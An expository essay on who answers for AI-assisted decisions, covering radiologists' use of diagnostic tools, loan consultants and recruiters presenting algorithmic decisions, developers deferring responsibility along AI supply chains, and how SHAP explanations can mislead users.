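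In the breast department, each radiologist evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. The tool marked suspicious areas with small shapes. Radiologists glanced at the marks and usually dismissed them, often as scars or harmless calcium deposits they had already noticed. They also disregarded the tool when it did not mark something that worried them.

The third department assessed bone age, which shows whether a child's skeleton is developing normally. The radiologist compares an x-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months. One radiologist said that if anybody asked how she knew it was 11 years and 8 months, she would have no answer. When the tool disagreed with them, these radiologists looked at the same x-ray and textbook again and rarely changed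 their minds.

### Why only one department checked

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: how much the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could consult.

The chest radiologists were most afraid of overlooking a nodule, perhaps one hidden behind a rib, so a tool that points to overlooked spots helped them. Breast radiologists also worried about missing things, but they found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was malignant, and extra marks on the image gave them more to decide. The bone-age radiologists had little doubt about their answers before they used the tool, but using it made them less certain.

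Checking took extra time in every department, though the researchers did not measure how much. A rough calculation shows why the breast radiologists might have been reluctant to spend it. A hundred patients at three minutes each take five hours, and one more minute per patient would add an hour and forty minutes. Chest radiologists were under pressure too, but one said the tool was worth the extra time because he knew his own limitations.

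Radiologists reading CT scans also had more evidence to examine than those assessing bone age. They could search many slices, change settings and often compare the scan with an older one. Bone-age radiologists had a single hand x-ray, and once they had looked at it twice, there wasn't much else to try.

All three explanations are plausible, but three departments are too few to show how much each one mattered. Time pressure fits the breast department best, and the lack of other evidence fits bone age best. The hospital could test the effect of time pressure by giving some breast radiologists an extra two minutes per patient for a month and seeing whether they began to check the tool's marks.

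Urbanside's breast radiologists were much harder to sway than the radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment. The Urbanside radiologists had years of experience with a tool that repeatedly marked harmless tissue, while those in the experiment were using a product that was new to them.

It is less clear that the breast radiologists did anything wrong. Lebovitz and colleagues call both their approach and the bone-age radiologists' "unengaged", and argue that when a human in the loop can't relate the tool's claims to her own, the decision is essentially automated. That fits someone who accepts every result without thinking, but most of the radiologists they describe in these departments ignored the results and made the diagnosis themselves. A radiologist who does this has her own reasons for the diagnosis and will have to answer for it, so she owns it more fully than anyone at Main Finance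 owned a refusal.

She gives up the chance to catch her own mistakes, and the study, which has no long-term data on patients' health, can't show how many she made. In one case, a radiologist had called a patient back because of a spot that the tool hadn't marked, and a colleague who examined the new images judged it benign. Relying on the tool might have spared that patient a second visit, but it might also have delayed another patient's cancer diagnosis. The chest radiologists' checking made them more confident, but the study can't show that it made their diagnoses more accurate.

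One chest radiologist said she knew of no colleague who looked less closely at a case because of AI, since "at the end of the day, you're still responsible". She may have been referring partly to legal liability. The hospital's routine probably also helped them stay attentive, because the radiologists had to reach their own judgement before they saw the tool's and so always had something to compare it with.

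### Explaining a decision someone else's software made

Consultants can tell an interviewer that they explain refusals well, but only observation shows what they tell customers. *‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) reports on consultants at a German bank between 2019 and 2025. The bank is apparently Main Finance again, since the number of employees and the year of automation match and Mayer worked on both studies. The researchers also followed seed sorters at a biotechnology company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm. None of these workers could easily overrule the AI system's decisions, but they all had to present them to somebody.

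When the bank's system refused a loan, it gave consultants a page of bulleted reasons that often puzzled them. For one customer with an above-average income and no debts, the page listed an unstable financial situation. Consultants didn't want to look ignorant, so they kept the screen turned away from customers and gave reasons of their own, such as a new income threshold due to inflation. "How should the customer know?" one of them asked. Mayer and colleagues call this "masking".

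Masking is worse for the customer than admitting that the computer refused and nobody at the branch knows why. If the consultant tells the courier that inflation has raised the income threshold, he may try to earn more, which won't remove the zeros from his file. He may also dispute her reason, which played no part in the decision. Mayer and colleagues watched one consultant insist that a customer must have a bad entry in his credit history. The customer, who knew of no outstanding debts, gave up and called it weird.

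This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which newcomers willingly showed customers the rejection on the screen. Mayer and colleagues don't divide the bank's consultants by experience, so the two studies may describe people with different levels of it. That would make some sense, because inventing a believable reason for refusing a loan takes some knowledge of banking.

The consultants had little reason to stop masking, because most customers applied only once or a few times over several years and didn't feel qualified to argue. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), an article for managers that seems to draw on the same fieldwork, adds that several customers had noticed the loan officers' uncertainty and that some moved to a competitor. A consultant learns nothing from a customer who leaves without complaining, but he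 may still think less of her, which makes her a minor example of Elish's crumple zone.

The seed sorters started out the same way. They had judged seeds by eye and by hand until the company introduced machines that scanned each seed and sorted it immediately, which gave the sorters no chance to overturn a decision. When supply chain managers asked why the machine had rejected part of a batch, the sorters blamed the colour, whether or not that was the reason. But these managers came back every week, and they complained because "colour" didn't help them decide which country a batch should go to.

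The sorters began to study the machine's images. They learned, for example, that uneven chlorophyll could mean some seeds would sprout late. They also ran small research projects on how features in the images related to results in the field. They then went through the images with the managers at weekly meetings. Mayer and colleagues call this "enhancing". One sorter said that managers should trust the advice because it was "also our advice".

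That comes close to ownership without causal responsibility. The sorters didn't decide which seeds the machine kept, but they could explain its choices and were prepared to defend them. Mayer and colleagues mainly show that managers accepted these explanations, not that the explanations were correct. Managers sometimes used them to reject a buyer's complaint and refuse a refund, so if a sorter had misread an image, the buyer would have paid for the mistake. The best protection against this was comparing the images with field results, and the loan consultants had no comparable check.

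### Recruiters and other managers

The recruiters welcomed their AI tool. Before it arrived in 2018, they had screened CVs and motivation letters and presented the chosen candidates to senior managers. The managers thought they knew better what the job required and complained that the recruiters were wasting their time. This hurt the recruiters, whose own appraisals depended on how many of their candidates passed the interview. The tool predicted candidates' suitability from patterns linking personality traits to employees' performance. Recruiters no longer saw CVs or letters and instead clicked a button to filter out everyone below a set threshold.

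The recruiters lost most of their influence over the shortlist but gained an argument that their clients might respect. They presented the tool's scores and graphs to the senior managers as facts derived from data, which Mayer and colleagues call "showcasing". One recruiter admitted having no idea why the tool had picked the traits shown.

Both the loan consultants, who hid the algorithm from clients, and the recruiters, who showed it off, could give clients reasons they didn't themselves understand. The recruiters presented the tool as more objective than themselves, which looks a little like agency laundering, but they no longer made the decision and so had little responsibility to shift. The term would better fit anyone at the company who chose the threshold and then pointed to the data.

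Mayer and colleagues also identify "calibrating", in which experts adjust the AI's outputs by technical means. If these adjustments change later decisions, the experts regain some causal responsibility, and they do so openly, unlike the consultant who changes a date on a form.

Human-resources managers also review documents that AI has written. In *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) discuss a randomised experiment that tested whether the name given to the AI affects this work. The participants were more than 1,200 managers doing a familiar task. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, they worked in human resources or finance and regularly reviewed job descriptions or budgets. They had 20 minutes to check five documents with planted errors. Everyone checked the same documents, but the researchers told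 some managers that an AI tool had produced them and others that the author was an AI employee named ALEX-3.

Managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee rather than as a tool. They also assigned individuals 9 percentage points less accountability for errors and the AI 8 points more. This result comes closer than most complacency experiments to linking missed errors with a weaker sense of responsibility, because changing the label affected both checking and blame while the errors and the time limit stayed the same. But managers may also have assumed that an "employee" was more competent than a "tool", and people might check a competent author's work less without feeling any less responsible. Asking the managers how many errors they had expected would help settle this.

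### How often it happens

Main Finance is a single case, but it is documented well enough to show that workers can influence a system that gives them no override. The interviews there also show how workers do this, and suggest that it is likely when a worker remembers having authority, likes the customer, and knows of an entry that the software doesn't verify. A manager at another bank could look for the same conditions.

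A manager can't learn from interviews how many of her consultants falsify forms. Strich and colleagues interviewed 39 consultants and say only that "some" did. If 8 of them had admitted it, the true share among the bank's consultants could plausibly have been anywhere from 11% to 36%, even if the 39 had been a random sample. People may also hide misconduct from an interviewer, or exaggerate how cunning they were.

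The supplier's logs would give a better count of how often consultants changed an entry after a refusal and then got an approval. But, as the former chief executive pointed out, a consultant who corrects a typing error produces the same record. The interviews help to explain why consultants changed entries.

The consultants were also describing their old jobs about two years after losing the power to decide, and may have remembered them as better than they were. Strich and colleagues acknowledge that they have only a snapshot, so they can't say whether the resentment faded. They also note that German labour law often prevents employers from dismissing or downgrading staff whose tasks a machine has taken over. Consultants with less protection might have been more careful about tricking the system, or might have left.

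Experienced consultants believed that their judgement of a customer was valuable, while Main Finance thought it caused defaults. Records of actual loans can help test these claims. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed loans by a financial technology company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation. The officers added more profit over the recommendations alone when the decision drew on more "soft" information, meaning knowledge that is hard to enter as a number, such as an impression of the owner's character. They added less when their interests diverged from their employer's, which economists call "agency issues".

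Both sides at Main Finance could find support here. Sarah's knowledge of how Tim handles money is soft information, and her friendship with him is a possible agency issue. She brings both to the same decision, so a bank that removes her judgement to prevent favouritism also loses her knowledge. Such knowledge may matter more for small-business loans than for small consumer loans, however, and profits don't show whether an officer regarded a decision as her own.

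A lender can also let its officers keep using their judgement and try to improve it. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. Those officers could act on their doubts, whereas a consultant at Main Finance who doubted a refusal could either pass it on to the customer anyway or falsify the form.

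## Interviews on how data scientists and domain experts divide responsibility

Main Finance's consultants couldn't change the rule that refused recent arrivals in Germany, but the people at the supplier who had approved it could have. Many models are made by people like these, whom the users never meet. When researchers have asked developers who should answer for what their models do, the developers have often named somebody else, such as a client, another engineer, or the professional who would eventually use the model.

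### Who makes the choices and who answers for them

People make at least five choices that determine how a model behaves: what it predicts, which data it learns from, what counts as the right answer in each past case, where the threshold is, and who monitors it after release.

A manager usually sets the goal, and a data scientist turns it into something a model can predict. The courier's bank wanted fewer bad loans, and its data scientist defined a bad loan as one that fell ninety days behind. A practitioner interviewed for *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (Orr and Davis, 2020) said that senior executives don't understand the models their data scientists produce, and that the instruction comes down to maximising profit. If the definition turns out badly, both can deny responsibility, the executive because he didn't choose it and the data scientist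 because she did what he asked.

Sometimes anyone at a company can see that a model has a bad target. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) describes a company that changed its shopping recommendations to get more clicks, and the model began recommending fuzzy pictures and "weird" content. A bad target can take longer to notice at a bank, which may wait two years to learn whether a loan went bad. In the meantime, a consultant who has never heard of the target's definition has to defend it to customers.

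Data scientists also choose which records to use, although other people produce them. The shopping company relied on data from a few familiar brands because cleaning the rest would have cost too much. This put less familiar brands at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to what shoppers wanted. In *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) found that when records are poor, developers working in low-resource settings may blame the people who collected them.

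In medicine, domain experts often supply the correct answers, called labels, that a model is trained on. Hopkins and Booth report that experts' labels were often inconsistent and that several companies had developed complex routines for reaching a consensus. If three vets label each scan independently, each is right 80% of the time, and the company takes the majority answer, about 90% of the labels will be right. But if the company keeps only the majority answer, nobody can later see which scans the vets disagreed about. A vet who lost the vote has also helped to train a model whose answers she would dispute. She is unlikely to be held responsible for the model's mistakes, although a vet who uses it may be.

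The threshold can be a joint decision. A healthcare start-up in the same study set different thresholds for different kinds of practitioners, because some tolerated more false alarms than others. Its chief operating officer called the model's blind spots "low risk", since a bad outcome meant a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 or $60. Hopkins and Booth respond that the patient might not agree. A thousand such patients would together pay about $240,000 more, and the practitioner, not the start-up, would face their questions about why.

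Monitoring is the easiest responsibility to leave unassigned. A pet-care start-up retrained its model whenever it collected new videos of dogs, and performance sometimes dropped unpredictably. The head of analytics at a real-estate company checked for data errors by occasionally running scripts. Only one of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees, who worked for a city government, described efforts to document such practices. Elsewhere, the checks could easily be lost when the person who remembered them changed jobs. Users may be the first to notice a model getting worse, but that doesn't help much unless someone is responsible for listening to them.

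### Leaving errors for a human to catch

Hopkins and Booth interviewed 17 people who used or directed machine learning outside large technology companies and universities, including engineers, executives and investors. Five accepted that their models might be biased but thought they were still safe to release because a human would have the final say. Three of the five expected users to override wrong assessments, and a city employee thought people could stop using the model. Hopkins and Booth call this deferred responsibility and find it troubling, since people often follow a model even when they would do better alone.

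Two of the five also thought users were capable enough to manage without extra support tools. A senior data scientist at another pet-care company was less confident. This interviewee worried about unintentionally undermining users' expertise and was working with designers to make the model's uncertainty more obvious.

Four of the five were among the 11 interviewees who worried about releasing a biased model by accident, so the group wasn't simply indifferent to bias. But none of the 17 interviewees reported having an effective way to evaluate fairness, and many were short of money and trained staff. Relying on a human reviewer was an inexpensive response to a problem they didn't know how to solve.

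Relying on the reviewer can also be reasonable, if the reviewer does catch the errors. Suppose a model would wrongly refuse 50 of every 1,000 applicants. Extra testing would let the data scientist prevent 40 of these refusals, and an attentive consultant would catch 90% of the rest. If both do their part, one wrong refusal gets through. If the data scientist skips the testing because she trusts the consultant, five get through. But if the consultant assumes she tested the model thoroughly, and so catches only 30% of the errors, 35 get through. The data scientist expected only four more errors than if she had done the testing, because she never found out how carefully the consultant checked.

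Some companies asked humans to review only the predictions in which the model had low confidence. This saves time, but it can't catch mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. The courier's case might be one of those mistakes, because the model can't distinguish his missing records from months in which he earned nothing, so the gaps wouldn't lower its confidence.

### Back to the client and on to the next engineer

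Hopkins and Booth's five interviewees passed responsibility on to users. The 21 Australian practitioners in Orr and Davis' study passed it both to users and to the people who had ordered the work. These practitioners came in equal numbers from universities, government and business, and their projects ranged from chatbots to autonomous weapons. They thought laws, employers and clients set the limits, practitioners built something within those limits, and then users and the machines themselves shaped what happened.

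Several practitioners treated ethics as something their superiors had already settled. One said an organisation's first concern was whether it would break the law, and called ethics "nebulous". Another praised a "highly, highly ethical company" whose motto guided its work, but couldn't remember what the motto's letters stood for. A third, who advised clients, said "ultimately, it's up to the client".

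The practitioners did accept responsibility for technical decisions. As one put it, somebody is always "telling you what to do, not how to do it". But the "how" can matter a lot. The bank's data scientist filled the gaps in the courier's income with zeros without being told to, and a manager who asked for fewer defaults would probably never have heard about it. One practitioner told Orr and Davis that clients don't raise accountability because they don't understand the algorithms well enough to ask. Another described making only the improvements to a system that could be done in an afternoon, because a better job would have taken a week. So a data scientist may rush a choice that matters to thousands of borrowers without the manager knowing about it.

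Some practitioners also expected unethical systems to fail in the market because users would reject them. That might happen with a phone app, but the courier chose a bank and could not compare the credit models that different banks used.

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, connect this habit to the way engineers build software. Engineers divide a large program into modules so that each person can work on one part without knowing the details of the others. This is often sensible, but the 27 AI practitioners in the study tended to treat responsibility for harm the same way. They readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm and nearly always thought dealing with it was somebody else's job.

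One participant in Widder and Nafus's interviews built demonstrations of machine translation out of existing parts. He didn't take full responsibility for the software framework he used, because others had made it. He didn't correct biased translations either, because he expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. Widder and Nafus say this sounded like a statement of fact, not an excuse. Another participant compared himself to somebody who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels.

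Participants believed that developers have more control over harm when they work closer to the final use, which would imply that responsibility should fall on the people at the end of the chain. But a technical lead who built virtual-reality software for defence clients, and so worked near the end, was glad that programme managers dealt with the users. This let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". The next person in the chain might be a soldier training with the software, who had even less influence over how it worked.

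Modular work doesn't always have this effect. One engineer watched videos of garment workers whom a potential client wanted to track, and saw that they worked from 6 am to 9 pm. The client called the project "object tracking", but she realised that the system would record workers on a break as doing nothing. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client lost interest. Another team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection into facial recognition. Both teams took responsibility for what others might do with their software, although the first didn't openly refuse the work and so never had to explain its decision to the client.

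Companies can also record a model's limits for the next user in a "model card", a short document that describes what the model is for and where it may fail. But Widder and Nafus found that developers often saw such documents as low-status paperwork and gave the job of writing them to contractors. A contractor who had no part in building the model may leave out what a user would need to catch an error.

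*Dislocated Accountabilities* has become a standard reference for the view that nobody is accountable for AI. *No One to Blame* (2026) cites it, among other works, for the claim that when several roles or teams share responsibility, accountability becomes so diluted that nobody can identify a single answerable person. The interviews support the weaker claim that developers often think someone else should be accountable. An investigator with access to the bank's emails could still find out who chose the zeros. The problem of many hands is easier to deal with when organisations keep good records.

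### How much weight the interviews can bear

Widder and Nafus, like Hopkins and Booth, recruited partly through people they knew and through referrals from participants. People tend to refer others who resemble them, so the 17 interviews may contain fewer than 17 independent views. Two of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees worked for the same company, and all but one of Widder and Nafus's participants were men. Five of the 17 interviewees deferred responsibility. Even if the 17 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 53%.

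Five may also be an undercount. Hopkins and Booth's published sample questions are about bias in general, not whether a human would catch the model's errors, so other interviewees may have held the same view without mentioning it.

It is hard to tell which way the recruitment biased the results. Several companies declined to talk to Hopkins and Booth, saying they didn't "do ML", although some advertised it. Orr and Davis think the people who agreed to speak to them probably differed from those who refused. If developers who care about ethics are more willing to discuss it, those who refused may pass even more responsibility to others. But people may play down their influence when a researcher asks them about harm.

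What developers say may not match what they do. An engineer who says that users will catch the mistakes might still test her model for months. Researchers could check by comparing interviews with test reports. Still, three teams heard similar justifications from people in different industries and countries, so the justifications probably aren't peculiar to a few employers. The interviews are much better evidence of how developers reason about responsibility than of how many reason this way.

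### Experts as partners and as data collectors

These studies include little about what domain experts think of the arrangement, and experts can have a much larger role in a model than checking its results. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) is a two-year study of the development of a hiring system at a large international organisation. The developers first wanted to get the experts "out the loop", so that the system's knowledge would come from data rather than recruiters' opinions.

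The developers went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it, and ended up combining it with machine learning. Working closely with the technology made both groups reflect on how they reached their conclusions. A researcher who had interviewed the developers only at the start might have reported their original plan as the way they worked.

An expert who has argued with developers about what makes a good candidate can know a lot about what the system counts in someone's favour. She is therefore better placed to take responsibility for its recommendations than the recruiter in Mayer and colleagues' study who had no idea why a tool had picked the traits it did. She should also be answerable for the criteria she helped to choose. But these developers and experts worked in a single organisation, and those elsewhere may not have two years to learn from each other.

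Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan describe a much worse relationship. They interviewed 68 developers who were building AI for low-resource settings and depended on domain experts, such as farmers and radiologists, for data. The developers treated these experts mainly as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data were poor, the developers blamed the experts, whom they saw as lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to discipline them.

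Sometimes the form may be at fault. A nurse might have to record "fever" or "no fever" for a patient who took paracetamol an hour ago. Either answer could be misleading data for the model, and two careful nurses might answer differently. A developer who sees only the inconsistent entries could easily mistake them for carelessness and send a supervisor, when the nurse could have told him the form needed a third option.

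All 68 interviewees were developers, so the study doesn't include the experts' version. Some experts probably did fill in forms carelessly. But the developers had little reason to invent such an unflattering account of how they treated the experts they relied on, so their account is more believable.

Problems with data can also take a long time to appear. Sambasivan led another study, of 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, on "data cascades", in which problems with data build up and cause harm later. The study reports a prevalence of 92% and describes the cascades as often avoidable. By the time the nurse's ambiguous entries lead to a wrong prediction, the developer who designed the form may be working on something else, and another nurse may be explaining the prediction to a patient.

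In the interviews, some developers don't trust domain experts to fill in a form before the model exists, while others trust them to catch the model's mistakes afterwards. These developers were different people in different countries, so nobody has shown that the same people hold both views. A company that combined them would rely on experts' judgement to correct a model after ignoring that judgement when building it.

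Researchers would learn more by interviewing both data scientists and domain experts about the same project. For *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) conducted 17 interviews with developers and domain experts, covering eight projects in seven countries. That is only about two interviews per project, but they could still show whether the two groups disagree.

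### When the firm buys its model

Many firms no longer need to build a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, points out that one general model can now support many different uses, which makes it harder to allocate responsibility. A small lender might connect such a model to its application forms and have an office manager instruct it in writing to sort applicants into "lend", "refuse" and "ask for more information".

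The office manager has now had a large part in choosing the target and the threshold, though she may think she has only written instructions. If she tells the model to "be cautious with irregular incomes", nobody can say whether that means refusing people at a 6% risk of default or at 9%. The supplier chose the training data and labels without this lender in mind. If the supplier updates the model, nobody at the lender has the job of checking whether its recommendations have changed.

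The lender's consultant also has nobody to ask. A consultant at the courier's bank could in principle phone the data scientist and find out about the zeros. Even Main Finance's consultants could ask the supplier questions through a live chat. At the small lender, the office manager knows what she asked the model to do but not how it turns an application into an answer.

Hopkins and Booth's interviews suggest how technical staff see this kind of dependence. The real-estate company's head of analytics stopped using proprietary models because they were hard to inspect when something went wrong. Undocumented changes to other companies' software interfaces had also often introduced errors into the data. Two language-learning start-ups considered paying for Google Translate, but it cost too much and raised concerns about flexibility and transparency. They built their own models instead and limited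 what their products could do.

These interviews took place before ChatGPT, and all three companies had someone who understood the drawbacks. A firm with no data scientist may worry less about an outside model because nobody there can trace an error to a change the supplier made. It is also less able to build an alternative.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a firm that uses an AI system may not know its risks. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not know that they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several companies' products work together. Suppose the lender's form leaves a missing month of income blank, a second company's import software turns blanks into zeros, and the general model treats a zero as a month without earnings. Each product might pass its own tests, but the courier would again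 be treated as having earned nothing, this time without anyone having decided it.

This example also helps reconcile two descriptions of how companies build AI. Widder and Nafus emphasise modularity, while Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), say that AI supply chains lack it. Both can be right, because engineers may divide their work and sense of responsibility into separate modules even though the resulting errors spread beyond them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* adds that companies keep few thorough records across the supply chain. This makes it difficult to find where something went wrong or who has the power to fix it, so each company can plausibly blame another.

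The lender can still do some monitoring without a data scientist. An experienced consultant could collect 50 old applications for which she knows what the system ought to recommend, and run them again after every update. If an update made the system wrong in 5% of all cases, she would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one mistake among the 50. But if the update affected only self-employed applicants and got one in ten of them wrong, she would have only a 27% chance of seeing a mistake with three of them in the set. The consultant should therefore include plenty of unusual customers, and choosing them requires knowledge of lending more than of AI.

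*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that the firm using the system remain primarily responsible, but that regulators take more account of what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The lender would then have to answer for using a general model to judge loans without testing it, and the import company might have to answer for turning blanks into zeros without telling anyone.

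### When users really do know better

Developers have a good reason to leave some judgements to users. The translation engineer couldn't know whether his software would end up in a hospital or a holiday app. A student building cancer-detection software told Widder and Nafus that he didn't know what the X-ray machine looked like or how its light levels affected his data. A radiologist knows much more about the machine and the patient. The chief technology officer of a real-estate start-up, interviewed by Hopkins and Booth, decided that humans should always do the company's property valuations, because what buyers want keeps changing.

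A user can know the context without knowing the model. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2025) uses an older framework to separate three gaps: the model may misrepresent reality, the user may misunderstand the model, and the user may be mistaken about reality. A developer who relies on users to correct the model is hoping they can close the first gap, but they may fail if they don't know what the model has assumed or are mistaken about reality themselves. The consultant knows a lot about the courier from eight years of account history, but she can't learn about the zeros from it.

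The developers' defence therefore works best when users have their own evidence about the case, know the model's main assumptions, and have the time and authority to disagree with it. Urbanside's chest radiologists met most of these conditions, while Main Finance's consultants had no authority to disagree.

Developers also need to hear about the mistakes that users find. If the consultant approves the courier's loan and tells nobody about the zeros, another consultant may miss the same mistake when the next self-employed person applies.

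Even good reviewers can't catch every kind of error, and bias is especially hard to see one case at a time. Suppose a model refuses 12% of salaried applicants and 18% of self-employed applicants who are just as likely to repay. A consultant who sees 20 self-employed people a month would see an average of 3.6 refusals among them, compared with 2.4 at the salaried rate. Chance alone often changes the monthly count by more than that. A data scientist with 10,000 past applications from each group could find the pattern in an afternoon. Yet Hopkins and Booth's five interviewees expected a human to make a biased model safe.

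So the defence is strongest for facts about a case that the developer couldn't have known, and weakest for patterns that only the developer can see. It also depends on what the developer tells the people who use the model. If the data scientist tells the consultants that the model treats missing income as zero, and they can correct the entry, she has divided the work sensibly. But if she knows about the zeros and doesn't mention them, the consultant's better knowledge of the courier doesn't excuse her.

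## Whether interpretability helps people own a model's output

If the data scientist doesn't tell the consultants about the zeros, a tool that shows which details of a case pushed the model's score up or down might reveal them. It could give the courier's consultant something to check and something to tell the courier. Whether it would also help her take ownership of the refusal depends on what it shows and what she can do about it.

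### Checking, justifying and settling blame

The consultant might use an explanation to check the refusal. To do that, she needs a reason she can compare with what she knows about the courier. "No income in five of the last twelve months" would work, because she can open his account and see the payments.

She might also use it to justify the refusal to him. Coeckelbergh (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that explanations matter partly because the people affected by a decision may demand reasons for it. An accurate explanation of the score can still be a bad reason for the refusal. The model did use five months of zero income, but the man was paid in all five months, so the explanation doesn't justify refusing him.

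If the courier complains, the bank might turn to the explanation to decide who is to blame. *Diffused responsibility*, a paper on diagnostic software, lists several possible sources of error, including data collection, training and use of the system. The bank's investigator would need to know who chose the zeros, who knew about them and who could have corrected them. The project's emails would be more useful for this than anything on the consultant's screen.

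### What a SHAP explanation shows

SHAP, a widely used tool, divides a model's score among its inputs. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a fair distribution of "credit". The method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a group's winnings among its players.

Suppose the bank's model uses only two details, recorded income and the size of the loan, and that applicants score 4% on average. If the model uses the courier's recorded income but loan sizes typical of other applicants, the average score is 6.6%. With his loan size and other people's incomes, it is 4.4%. With both of his details, it is 7.4%. His income therefore adds 2.6 points if it comes first and 3.0 points if it comes second, and SHAP takes the average:

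$$\phi_{income} = \frac{(6.6 - 4.0) + (7.4 - 4.4)}{2} = 2.8$$

The same calculation gives 0.6 points for the size of the loan. The average score and the two contributions add up to 7.4%. With more details, the method averages over every order in which they could come. (SHAP often reports contributions in log-odds, which are harder to read than percentage points.)

SHAP would show the consultant that recorded income counted most against the courier, which is a good reason to check it. She couldn't tell from this that the record was wrong, because SHAP explains how the model used a figure and includes no information about what the courier really earned.

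Correcting his income would lower the score by 2.4 points, to 5%, and get him the van. This differs from the 2.8 points in the explanation because SHAP compares his recorded income with other people's incomes, not with his true income. The explanation also leaves out the 6% threshold and the ninety-day definition of default, so a consultant could memorise every contribution without knowing what the bank counts as a bad loan.

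Sometimes the ranking itself is misleading. Kaur and colleagues point out that when a model contains the same information in several forms, its importance is split among them and each looks minor. If the bank stored the courier's income in five nearly identical columns, each would get a little over half a point, and the size of the loan would move to the top of the list. The consultant might then advise him to borrow less. But even with a loan of typical size, he would score around 6.6%, and the bank would still refuse him.

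### Builders, breakers and consumers

Someone who knows couriers would suspect the zeros sooner than someone who knows only the model. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies about how they make models understandable. They found that much of the work consists of people who know the subject and people who know the model talking to each other.

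They distinguish three roles. Model builders design and test the model. Model breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, know enough about the field, the product or the law to find faults in the model. Model consumers, such as doctors and bank representatives, use the results. One person can have several roles.

The conversations start before the model is built. One data scientist in finance asked business staff what they thought drove the outcome, then went through the possible variables with them. In heavily regulated industries, some builders worked with auditors on a "model white paper" that explained each variable and why using it wouldn't break the law. During building, breakers helped choose test cases where they knew how the model should behave. After release, builders had to track down errors, some of which came from the surrounding software rather than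 the model.

Consumers mostly wanted explanations after release. Bank representatives were keen to learn how to turn a refusal into a loan. Such an explanation would help the courier correct his records, but it would also have shown Main Finance's consultants which entry to falsify.

A data scientist in healthcare reported that doctors wanted to see the five factors they always look at, not a ranking of 200. A doctor could easily discuss an explanation limited to those five with a patient, but wouldn't know if the model had relied heavily on a sixth. Simplifying an explanation this way can help a doctor justify a result but make it harder to check.

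Hong and colleagues' interviewees also used explanations to build trust between people. One described interpretability as "communication between people, not necessarily just about person and model". Another had spent years winning over his company's auditors and lawyers, which gave him more freedom in choosing models and reduced the monitoring required. If the auditors understood his models well, they may have been right to relax. They may also have come to trust him and approved his next model with less scrutiny. A third interviewee worried that teams were building assumptions on top of assumptions because everyone around them seemed to trust AI.

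Hong and colleagues don't say who must answer for what, but the roles they describe suggest a reasonable division. Builders should answer for choices such as the zeros and for telling the others about them. Product managers should answer for the goal, auditors for the legal approval, and domain experts for the variables and test cases they agreed to. Consumers should answer for what they do with a result and for the reasons they give the customer.

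This division is fair only if people had a chance to see what they were approving. Suppose a lending expert approved a variable called "monthly income" and nobody told her that the data scientist had filled the gaps with zeros. She isn't answerable for the zeros. She is answerable if the white paper explained them and she signed it without reading it. If nobody tested the model on a self-employed customer, the data scientist and the expert share the fault, because the data scientist knew about the gaps and the expert knew which customers were likely to have them.

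Seventeen of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so most of what the study reports about consumers comes from people who build models for them. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), a study of 18 practitioners at a large technology company, supports its emphasis on cooperation, at least among builders. It traced the practitioners' difficulties partly to the social nature of interpretability work and to differing practices across teams.

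### Data scientists who trusted their charts

The people who build a model can't explain it to others if they misread their own tools. Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and census data in which the researchers had planted problems. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, much as a careless data scientist might fill in missing values. The model then treated being 38 as a strong sign of a high income.

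Some participants used SHAP, and the others used a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough that a chart can show the effect of each variable directly. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd about age, although one question asked about age and income. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the effect of being 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The zeros in the courier's file are a similar mistake, so the bank's data scientist could have studied a SHAP chart and still missed them.

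Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. When they asked what the scores on the charts represented, 5.6% of participants answered accurately for charts that explained a single prediction, and 1.9% did for the other charts. About half didn't understand the scores at all.

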